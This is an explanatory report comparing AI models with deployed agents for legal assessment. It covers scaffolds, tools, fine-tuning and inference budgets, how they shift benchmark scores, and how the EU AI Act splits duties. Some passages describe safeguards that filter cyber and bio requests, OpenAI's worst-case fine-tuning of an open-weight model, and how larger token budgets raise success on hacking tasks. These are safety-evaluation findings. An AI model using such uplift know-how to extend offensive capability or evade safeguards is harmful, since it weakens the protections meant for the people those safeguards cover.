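# Model or deployed agent: what should AI law assess?

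## What is the difference between an AI model and a deployed agent?

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers learned during training, called weights or parameters, and an architecture that determines how those numbers turn an input into an output. An AI agent is a model connected to other software so that it can act as well as answer. It may edit files, run programs, search the web or send messages, often over many steps with little supervision. The model inside an agent is called its underlying model, and the whole assembly is called an agent system.

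The distinction matters in law because different people supply the parts at different times. A developer trains, tests and releases a model. The developer, its customers and unrelated software firms then keep adding instructions, tools and permissions for as long as the model is in use. A legal duty to assess "the AI" has to specify which of these it covers.

Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the difference. If a programmer types "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the tests, read the errors, find and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again, with each result shaping the next step, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The model does the reasoning, but on its own it can only produce text. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." A harness, also called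 a scaffold, is the software around a model that plans steps, calls tools, keeps notes and retries.

### The layers of a coding agent

| Layer | In Claude Code | Who usually controls it | Can it change after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The parameters of a Claude model such as Opus or Sonnet | Anthropic | Normally fixed for a given version, but a user can switch models in mid-session |
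| Fine-tuning | Further training that adjusts the weights | Anthropic; for models with public weights, anyone who downloads them | Yes, and the result is a different set of weights |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede every conversation | Anthropic writes it; a user can extend or replace it | Yes, without retraining |
| Scaffold | The loop that calls tools, condenses long conversations and starts helper agents | Anthropic, or a firm that builds on its software kit | Yes, with each software version |
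| Tools | File editing, commands, web search, outside services | Anthropic for the built-in ones; users, employers and third parties for the rest | Yes, whenever someone connects one |
| Memory | Instruction files, and notes that the agent saves | The user, and the agent as it works | Yes, through ordinary use |
| Permissions | Rules on what the agent may do without asking | The user, within limits an employer can set | Yes, in mid-session |
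| Safeguards | Classifiers that screen requests and actions | Mostly Anthropic | Yes, and they can differ between customers |
| Inference budget | An effort level that governs how much the model reasons | The user, starting from Anthropic's default | Yes, in mid-session |

The third column understates how many people can shape one agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code loads its definitions of helper agents from six places: the built-in set, plugins, the user's settings, the project's settings, command-line options and the organisation's policy. Later definitions override earlier ones, so the employer's policy overrides the rest. Outside services connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving AI tools access to data and software, and plugins bundle such connections with instructions. Other companies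 can also build the same loop into their own applications and, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, control its tools, permissions, cost limits and output.

Scaffolds differ considerably between vendors. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compares five and counts 34 tools in Google's Gemini CLI but four default tools in OpenHands, an open-source agent that relies on outside connections for the rest. OpenAI's Codex runs commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a bad command can do, while the command-line version of OpenHands has no sandbox. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) distinguishes the scaffold from the user's instructions. A user's instruction file may tell the agent always to run the tests before saving its work, but the code that runs them, reads the failures and attempts a repair is part of the scaffold, which the vendor writes.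 The agent's behaviour depends on both the instructions and the scaffold.

Two people with the same version of Claude Code may therefore be running different agents, with different instruction files and different notes saved from earlier corrections. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes load at the start of each session. Anthropic provides a "bare" mode that skips nearly all of this, and recommends it when users need the same result on every machine.

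The software and settings around a model can also change after release while its weights stay the same. In the spring of 2026, some users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. On March 4, the company lowered the default effort level from high to medium to cut waiting times. On March 26, it shipped an update meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions, but a bug made the software clear it again on every turn, and the agent lost track of why it had done things. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter text, which lowered performance by 3% on one later evaluation. The API, through which outside developers call the model directly, was unaffected, so an assessor who tested the model that way would have found nothing wrong.

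Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first either. Users could have turned the effort level back up, but most kept the default, so whoever sets a default has more control over an agent than a list of formal powers suggests.

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Requests they flag go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, initially for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, has the same weights but lifts some of those safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for biology researchers that would remove the biology safeguards and keep the cybersecurity ones. In the company's tests, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, the classifiers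 kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Whether the model can help with a cyberattack therefore depends on whether the classifiers count as part of the model.

### Where the model ends

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) try to define the boundary between models and systems. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, with some double counting in both figures. The definitions of "model" were also less detailed, and many did little more than describe a model as part of a system. Sun and colleagues attribute the imbalance to a long-standing focus on systems in AI governance. This gap becomes a practical problem when regulators, notably in the EU,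 assign different duties to the makers of models and the makers of systems.

Part of the confusion comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Many official definitions descend from it by way of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose wording regulators often borrow. In the textbook, a model is an agent's picture of the world, which the agent consults before choosing an action. The OECD's 2022 framework kept that sense in its text. In a 2024 document, the OECD instead described the model as a core component that makes inferences. This is much closer to what engineers now mean, but Sun and colleagues count five competing descriptions in that document.

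Their own working definition limits a model to "trained parameters and their architecture", where architecture means the exact computation that uses the parameters, not a general family of designs. A system is one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and whatever settings and components connect them. An element of a system belongs to the model if it is a component that consists of trained parameters. Agents are clearly systems under this definition. The EU AI Act's recitals likewise treat a model as needing further components before it becomes a system.

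The test sorts most hard cases cleanly:

- A fine-tuning adapter, such as one made by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), is a small set of extra parameters that someone trains and attaches to a frozen model. It belongs to the model.
- Retrieval-augmented generation looks up documents and hands them to the model along with the question. The database contains data and no trained parameters, so it belongs at most to the system.
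- A system prompt is text, and temperature, which governs how the software picks each word, is a setting. Neither belongs to the model, however much it alters the output.

The same distinction applies to data. Training data falls under the model because it shaped the parameters, while data that the software fetches at run time falls under the system. Italy's data protection authority encountered this difference in 2023, when it temporarily restricted ChatGPT partly over the personal data OpenAI had used in training. The order applied to the service, although that data had already shaped the model's weights.

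Filters are harder to classify. A filter that works by fixed rules is clearly outside the model, but a trained classifier has its own parameters. Sun and colleagues say in one place that such a classifier may count as part of the model, and in another that output filters and guardrails are system-level components. The easiest way to reconcile these statements is to treat a trained filter as a second model within the same system, since it makes its own inferences and can run without the first. On that reading, Fable 5's classifiers are part of the product, and the underlying model that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5 includes only the shared weights.

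It is harder to say where the system ends. Sun and colleagues leave open whether an agent's tools are part of it. Claude Code's built-in file editor surely is, but a connection to another company's messaging service might not be. So the definition is fairly clear about what remains a model but much less clear about what makes up the agent, where most of the later additions occur.

Companies and legislators do not consistently separate models from systems in their documents. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and moved to "system cards" from GPT-4 onward. Google DeepMind still used "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although that document describes product-level safety filtering. *California SB 53* (2025), a statute on the largest AI developers, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system", in terms close to the OECD's definition of a system. It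 then identifies the models it covers by the computing power used to train them.

The boundary between a model and a deployed system can matter in a criminal case. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers, who later appealed, argued that the capacity for sexual content was inherent in the model. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at the developers' changes to the system prompt, their safety settings and the design of the app.

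### Trigger, object and duty holder

A legal rule about agents can apply to any of four units. The weights are the trained parameters as the developer leaves them. The product is what a company offers under one name, including its prompts, safeguards and updates. A configuration is one exact combination of model version, scaffold, tools, permissions, safeguards and inference budget. The company is the firm that develops or deploys the other three, including its security, testing and internal use of AI.

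People who argue for "regulating models" or "regulating companies" often conflate three things that drafters can decide separately: the trigger, which brings a duty into force; the object examined, which someone must test, document or report on; and the duty holder, who must comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, separate a law's trigger from its substance and point out that a threshold based on a model can trigger duties covering all of a company's conduct. Those duties could address the risk that staff might sabotage the company's systems, which no test of a model would reveal.

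A law's drafters have a practical reason to choose a trigger that differs from the object the law assesses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Developers can count the arithmetic operations in a training run, but danger is much harder to measure. A drafter may therefore use the operation count to decide who is covered, then require those covered to work on the danger.

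California's SB 53 mixes its units in this way. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must publish a report on that model. Large developers, whose annual revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeds $500 million, must also publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from their own internal use of their models. All these duties fall on the developer that trained the model or began to train it, so a start-up that builds an agent on someone else's model does not become a frontier developer merely by adding tools and a scaffold.

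Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger is based on a company's spending and sets no threshold for individual models. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. One duty they suggest would require such a company to disclose dangerous new tendencies in any model or system, including agent systems, that it trains, stores or deploys.

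Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have regulated AI systems based on how they were used. It would have applied where a system made decisions that materially affected a person's access to services such as banking or to opportunities such as jobs. It would have required paperwork about those uses and placed duties on parties including developers, distributors and business users other than small businesses.

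Suppose a bank builds a loan-processing agent on Claude. A law could apply when the underlying model's training compute exceeds a threshold, and require the bank to test the exact configuration it runs. Another law could use the same threshold but require Anthropic to test the model's weights before any bank uses them. Only the first law would require anyone to examine the agent that handles the loans.

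## How much can tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and inference budgets add to the same model?

A test of the weights alone is reliable only if the rest of the agent makes little difference, but it often makes a large one. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, one model nearly doubled its score on hard command-line tasks when researchers moved it to a scaffold that suited it better, and larger inference budgets let models finish hacking exercises they would otherwise have failed. In other experiments, changing the scaffold or raising the budget made almost no difference. The effect depends on the model, the task and how good the original set-up was.

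### Converting gains into training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put such gains on one scale. They reviewed post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its main training run, such as giving it a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. Ten extra points on a maths test are not comparable to ten on a general-knowledge test, so they asked how much more training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), would have produced the same improvement.

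The compute-equivalent gain compares an enhancement with additional training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C gets a certain benchmark score, and an enhancement raises that score. If a similar model without the enhancement would need training compute C′ to reach the higher score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score on that benchmark as much as using five times the training compute would.

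Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, illustrates how the gain is calculated. Its base model took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations to train. On tests of facts, maths and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, a far larger model that took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, or about 21 times as many. Davidson and colleagues therefore put the gain at more than 20. This is a minimum because Toolformer did better than GPT-3. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps of 128 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 6 billion parameters needs about 10^19 operations for this, or roughly 0.1% of the original training. Toolformer also had a translation tool, but its translation scores did not improve significantly, so the gain on translation was 1.

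Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But Davidson and colleagues took their scores from other people's papers rather than running experiments, and often had to compare models from different families. They estimated a gain of 1.2 million for a maths model that took a majority vote among its own answers, and considered figures of that kind implausible. A gain can also be high because extra training does little for a particular benchmark. The measure fails when the unenhanced model cannot attempt the task, as with an agent that ran chemistry experiments through a laboratory robot.

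Later researchers have mostly dropped the conversion. They run the same model on the same tasks, vary the setup around it, and report the scores and often the costs. Their results suggest that scaffolds help much less reliably than the 2023 figures implied, and that the inference budget matters far more.

### Scaffolds

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four scaffolds on three sets of tasks, and added the vendors' own scaffolds for Claude and GPT. Every scaffold asked the model for high reasoning effort and otherwise mostly kept its default settings. The widest differences appeared on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

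| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Vendor's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | not tested |

Claude beats GPT by 8 points in OpenHands but loses to it by 30 in PI. Each figure comes from one scored run per task, so a gap of two or three tasks means little, but Claude solved 36 tasks in one scaffold and 19 in the other. Its scores varied less on the other two sets of tasks, from 58% to 69% on general terminal work and from 43% to 54% on professional workflows.

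Judging by the run logs, some of these gaps seem to come from how the scaffolds handle stalled commands and repeated errors. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs hung on a final command that never returned. OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. That rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. On one task, Kimi completed its design in OpenHands, sent the malformed edit four times, and was cut off before it had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen. Li and colleagues classified a sample of runs by hand and found that the models themselves started 180 of 192 responses to errors. A scaffold seems to matter less for any skill it adds than for whether it passes errors back in a form the model can use. Much of the gain from switching to a better scaffold is performance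 that the worse one had lost.

That would explain why other comparisons find so little. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the research group METR, tested whether commercial coding agents would beat METR's own plain scaffolds. It compared time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, reads the result and acts again. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to gauge their uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of samples. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. METR admits that its connections to the two products were rough, and the products are designed for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user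 was there.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a similar result on 36 long AI research tasks. Three models ran each task three times in Claude Code, in their native scaffolds and in the open-source OpenCode. When only the best of the three runs counted, no model's score varied by more than 0.035 between scaffolds, and the ranking of the models never changed. Average scores varied slightly more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi-K2.7-Code, which suggests that the scaffold mainly affected how reliably the model did its best work.

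A scaffold can change what a model costs to run even when it barely changes the success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models on 50 tasks in three open-source scaffolds. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although different ways of counting tokens may explain part of that. Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions, including a shared set of working methods, which probably narrowed the gap in success rates.

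The largest figure from a pre-registered study comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which tested five models on questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. This 28-point gap excludes many Claude runs that were spoiled by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. A third scaffold, which wrote a plan and then carried it out, had the same tools as the planner-actor-rater scaffold, and in Starace's regression the two had nearly equal advantages over ReAct for Opus. Some of the 28 points may therefore come from the difference in tools.

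Elaborate scaffolds have no general advantage. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems graded by automated tests. GPT-4o solved 23.2% of them in SWE-agent, which lets the model decide each step, and 38.8% in Agentless, which takes it through a fixed sequence. The survey concludes that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen commands can get nearly the same performance from a model as a full framework. Vendors' own scores for recent Claude and Gemini models are only about 2 to 4 points above the best open-source results.

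### Tools

Researchers rarely change only the tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists scaffold changes made with the model held fixed, and nearly all of them also altered the prompts, the handling of context or the checking of results. In one exception, the software company Vercel raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to two. One company's agent is limited evidence, but it shows that adding tools can reduce performance.

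Benchmark scores are a poor guide to what a tool contributes, since they cover tasks that the agent can already attempt. Better search might improve the credit decisions of the bank's loan-processing agent by a few points, whereas permission to transfer money would give it a new ability without changing its scores. The clearest research example is the 2023 chemistry agent. GPT-4 could describe a synthesis in text, but it could not carry one out until it was connected to liquid-handling equipment.

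### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a fair comparison keeps the starting model the same. Much of the evidence concerns small coding models with public weights. *SWE-Dev* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters solved 36.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a 30% improvement over the starting model. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) lists three models of the same size that scored 54.2%, 56.1% and 62.4%, all in the SWE-agent scaffold. Newer projects can start from newer models, so better fine-tuning may not explain the whole increase.

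*SWE-TRACE* (2026) gives a closer comparison, among models with 4 billion parameters. An earlier project reached 27.6% through further training on worked examples, and 33.4% after adding reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts. The SWE-TRACE recipe reached 38.9%, about 11 points more than training on worked examples alone.

Such gains can be narrow. In the 2023 review, the fine-tuning that turned GPT-3 into an instruction-following assistant raised people's ratings of how well it followed instructions by as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but it brought no gain on many standard language tests. The gains can also depend on the scaffold. Li and colleagues cite a training system called Polar that improved one model by 22.6 points when the model ran in Codex, but by only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the scaffold from the model's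 own developer. The model had presumably already learned to use Qwen Code.

Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with public weights, OpenAI tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company trained the model to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it used tasks related to creating threats and gave the model web browsing. For cybersecurity, it used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the level that the company classes as high risk. Even a well-funded team with full access to the weights could not bring the model up to the frontier by fine-tuning it. But OpenAI was deciding whether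 to release its own model, and outsiders with later methods or better data might get further.

### Inference budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has produced much of the evidence on inference budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with one simple scaffold and far more tokens than usual. When a conversation grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older parts with a summary. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and a task counted as solved if any submission was right. The table gives the average improvement over results at the budgets typical of published evaluations.

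| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
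| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already allow millions of tokens there, and going from 7.3 million to 10 million is a modest increase. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post, starts from 1 million tokens and reports a rise of about 25% on software tasks by 10 million. On HealthBench, the typical budget is tiny, but multiplying it by more than 600 still produced almost no gain.

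Larger token budgets help most clearly on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. According to the July post, the best models with 2.5 million tokens had an 80% chance of completing narrow hacking tasks that take a skilled person roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed a simulated network attack that AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours.

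AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes. An agent attacking a system, for example, finds out at once whether an exploit worked. The results in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) fit that explanation. The paper calculates what completed runs would have scored had they stopped at lower spending limits, starting at $0.80 per task. Larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, an offensive security benchmark, by amounts that varied between models, but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive benchmark. METR likewise saw little change when it raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens.

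Ordinary users can adjust the inference budget through an effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at each of its five settings. Between the lowest and the highest, output for the whole test rose elevenfold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens, and the score on the firm's general index rose from 58 to 66. Scores can differ much more between settings on a difficult test. According to Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 shows that the model scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum on a hard set of programming tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored between 5% and 6% at every setting. A regulator who asked for Fable 5's score without specifying the effort setting could accurately be given either figure.

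### Repeated attempts

A user can also spend an inference budget on several attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 5% chance of success per attempt becomes a 64% chance of at least one success over 20 attempts.

Real models solve far fewer tasks than the formula predicts. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a coding model that solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt. With p = 0.486 and k = 10, the formula gives 1 − 0.514^10, or 99.9%, but the model solved 74.0% within ten attempts.

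The main reason is that tasks differ in difficulty, and 48.6% is an average over all of them. A model that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest would average 50% on the first attempt and still 50% after ten, because any task it fails once is one it can never solve. Real tasks lie between these extremes, but any spread in difficulty pulls the result below what the formula predicts. Attempts at one task also come from the same weights, with the same gaps in knowledge. When a model can see its earlier attempts, it tends to repeat itself. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, when models weren't told whether they were right, more than 90% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers.

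Someone must also recognise the successful attempt. The 74.0% counts a problem as solved if any of ten patches passes the benchmark's tests. A programmer without those tests has no way to know which of the ten works. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model received feedback from the software on whether each one was correct, and 9 points when it did not. A programmer with a good test suite or a hacker guessing passwords can check each attempt, but a user who wants a medical opinion usually cannot.

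Software can do some of the choosing. *SWE-TRACE* adds a guided search while the agent works, which raised its 30-billion-parameter model's score from 63.5% to 71.2% with no further training. The same method raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by less than two percentage points.

### Do newer models gain less?

If newer models gained less from good scaffolds and extra attempts, a test of the bare model would become a better guide to the deployed agent over time. Some results point that way. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) ran models through banking cases in five scaffolds and checked whether they followed conduct rules. The scaffold made a statistically significant difference for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the study detected none for its successor, V4.1 Flash. However, the overall test for whether scaffold effects differed between models narrowly missed statistical significance, and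 the study measured rule-following rather than capability. The scaffold also still seemed to matter for another recent model, which complied in 93.6% of cases when a second reviewer checked its work and 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy.

Splitting a budget across separate attempts seems to help newer models less. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones at the same total budget, and found that newer models benefited less from the split on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the most recent models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

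For the same reason, newer models can gain more from a larger budget. In AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens took an earlier model from tasks worth about 40 minutes of skilled work to tasks worth about four hours. The current best went from two hours to 14. The proportional gains are similar, at about six and seven times, but the newer models gained nearly four times as many hours. Across the past year's models, AISI found that progress looked about 60% faster at the higher budget, so a test with a fixed token limit understates what models can do by more each year.

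The effect of scaffolds shows no clear trend as models improve. On GAIA's easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Anthropic's smallest model to 13 for the middle one and 3 for the largest, after Starace excluded the faulty runs. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A strong model has little to gain from a better scaffold on easy tasks, but a poor scaffold can still lower its score on hard ones. The 27-point range that Li and colleagues found for Claude Opus 5 dates from October 2026, so it is hard to argue that these differences are disappearing.

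Scaffold improvements also transfer badly between tasks and models. For four of the five models in that study, the best scaffold varied with the set of tasks, and GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in Codex, its own vendor's product. In Starace's experiment, the planner-actor-rater scaffold clearly helped Claude models on hard questions, but its advantages for Gemini and GPT were too small to distinguish from zero. A firm that upgrades the model inside a well-tuned agent may therefore lose some of the benefit of its tuning.

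### What matters most, and what it costs an outsider

For tasks where success is easy to check, the inference budget probably matters most, and it takes the least skill to increase. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a hacking run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a hundred runs would cost roughly $1,000. Some models cost more at the top end. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the average cost of one of its index tasks at $26.54, with a 44-minute wait. That is still far less than the cost of the compute for training a frontier model, which Davidson and colleagues cited as about $50 million for GPT-4.

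Changing the scaffold can matter as much for a badly matched model, and several good scaffolds are free. Switching may also save money: GPT-6 Astra scored 60% in PI at $4.66 per task and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94. Most of the effort goes into working out which scaffold suits the model and the job. According to Starace, METR once spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two models. An outsider can now start from the adapters and 6,204 run logs that Li and colleagues published.

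Fine-tuning costs more and is possible on fewer models, since an outsider needs either public weights or the developer's permission. But a hobbyist can afford to fine-tune small models. *SERA* (2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter coding agent, the one that scored 54.2%, for about $2,000, or 40 days on a single graphics processor. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a 9-billion-parameter model took between 168 and 401 processor-hours per run. At SERA's implied price of about $2 an hour, that is roughly $350 to $840, excluding data preparation and failed runs.

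Tools have no comparable price list. Connecting an agent to an existing service may take a few minutes, and the cost depends on the service. A tool that gives the agent access to a bank account or a laboratory may matter more than any other change, even if it adds nothing to a test score.

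## How does the EU AI Act divide an agent between model rules and system rules?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no separate category for AI agents. It has one set of rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and another for AI systems. An agent is usually a system with a GPAI model inside it, so both sets apply, often to different companies. The model rules depend on what the model can do, and the system rules depend mainly on what the system is for.

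### Models, systems and general-purpose systems

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. It operates with some level of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents meet every element of this definition. For instance, an agent influences its surroundings when it sends emails or changes a database, and it adapts when it builds up a memory.

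A GPAI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before the developer places them on the market, which means first supplying them commercially in the EU.

The Act defines models and systems separately for legal certainty, according to Recital 97 in its explanatory preamble. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles.

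Article 3 also defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a GPAI model and can serve a variety of purposes. Claude Code probably qualifies, since people can use it for many kinds of tasks. An agent that only processes loans probably does not, even if it uses the same model. The label has little effect on a company's duties, because the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI, Chapter V, regulates the models, while general-purpose systems fall under the ordinary system rules.

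### One loan agent, two sets of duties

Suppose again that a bank builds a loan-processing agent on Claude. Anthropic is the model's provider because it developed the model and placed it on the market under its own name. Under Chapter V, which has applied to such providers since August 2, 2025, Anthropic must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, a status explained below, Anthropic must also evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires Anthropic to test how the bank's agent treats loan applicants.

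The bank is the agent's provider because it developed the agent and put it into service for its own use. It is also the deployer, the party that uses the system under its authority. If a software firm had built the agent and sold it to the bank, the firm would be the provider and the bank only the deployer. Annex III of the Act lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The bank therefore has to manage the agent's risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, arrange human oversight, and meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

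The bank has to show that the loan agent meets these requirements before using it, but it can do this assessment itself, even though it built the agent. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can require an outside assessor.

The bank cannot do this well without Anthropic's help, since it cannot inspect Claude's weights or training. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. This duty exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of GPAI models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act so that breaches of the duty can lead to fines.

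The same kind of agent can have very different duties in another job. Nannini and colleagues sort agents by what they do and list the rules that each type triggers. Four of their categories show how much depends on use:

| Agent | Typical actions | System rules in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, drafts rejections | High-risk |
| Finance | Checks invoices, triggers payments, reconciles accounts | High-risk if it assesses creditworthiness |
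| Customer service | Answers queries, processes refunds | Transparency; high-risk if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
| Coding | Writes and runs code, deploys it to test servers | Transparency |

An agent's power to act has little effect on this classification. A finance agent that pays invoices can do more immediate damage than one that only ranks loan applicants, but only the ranking agent is high-risk. Adding a payment tool to the bank's agent would not change its category. Programming is not a listed use, so the three product changes that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026 would not have breached the high-risk rules on accuracy even if those rules had been in force.

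Those rules are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit and recruitment. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If the bank launches its agent in November 2027, its duties may depend on whether a later model upgrade or new tool counts as a significant design change, which the Omnibus does not define.

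Other system rules already apply to agents. The Act's original bans on practices such as harmful manipulation took effect in February 2025. Its transparency rules, which cover agents that interact with people or generate content, took effect in August 2026.

### How a model acquires systemic-risk status

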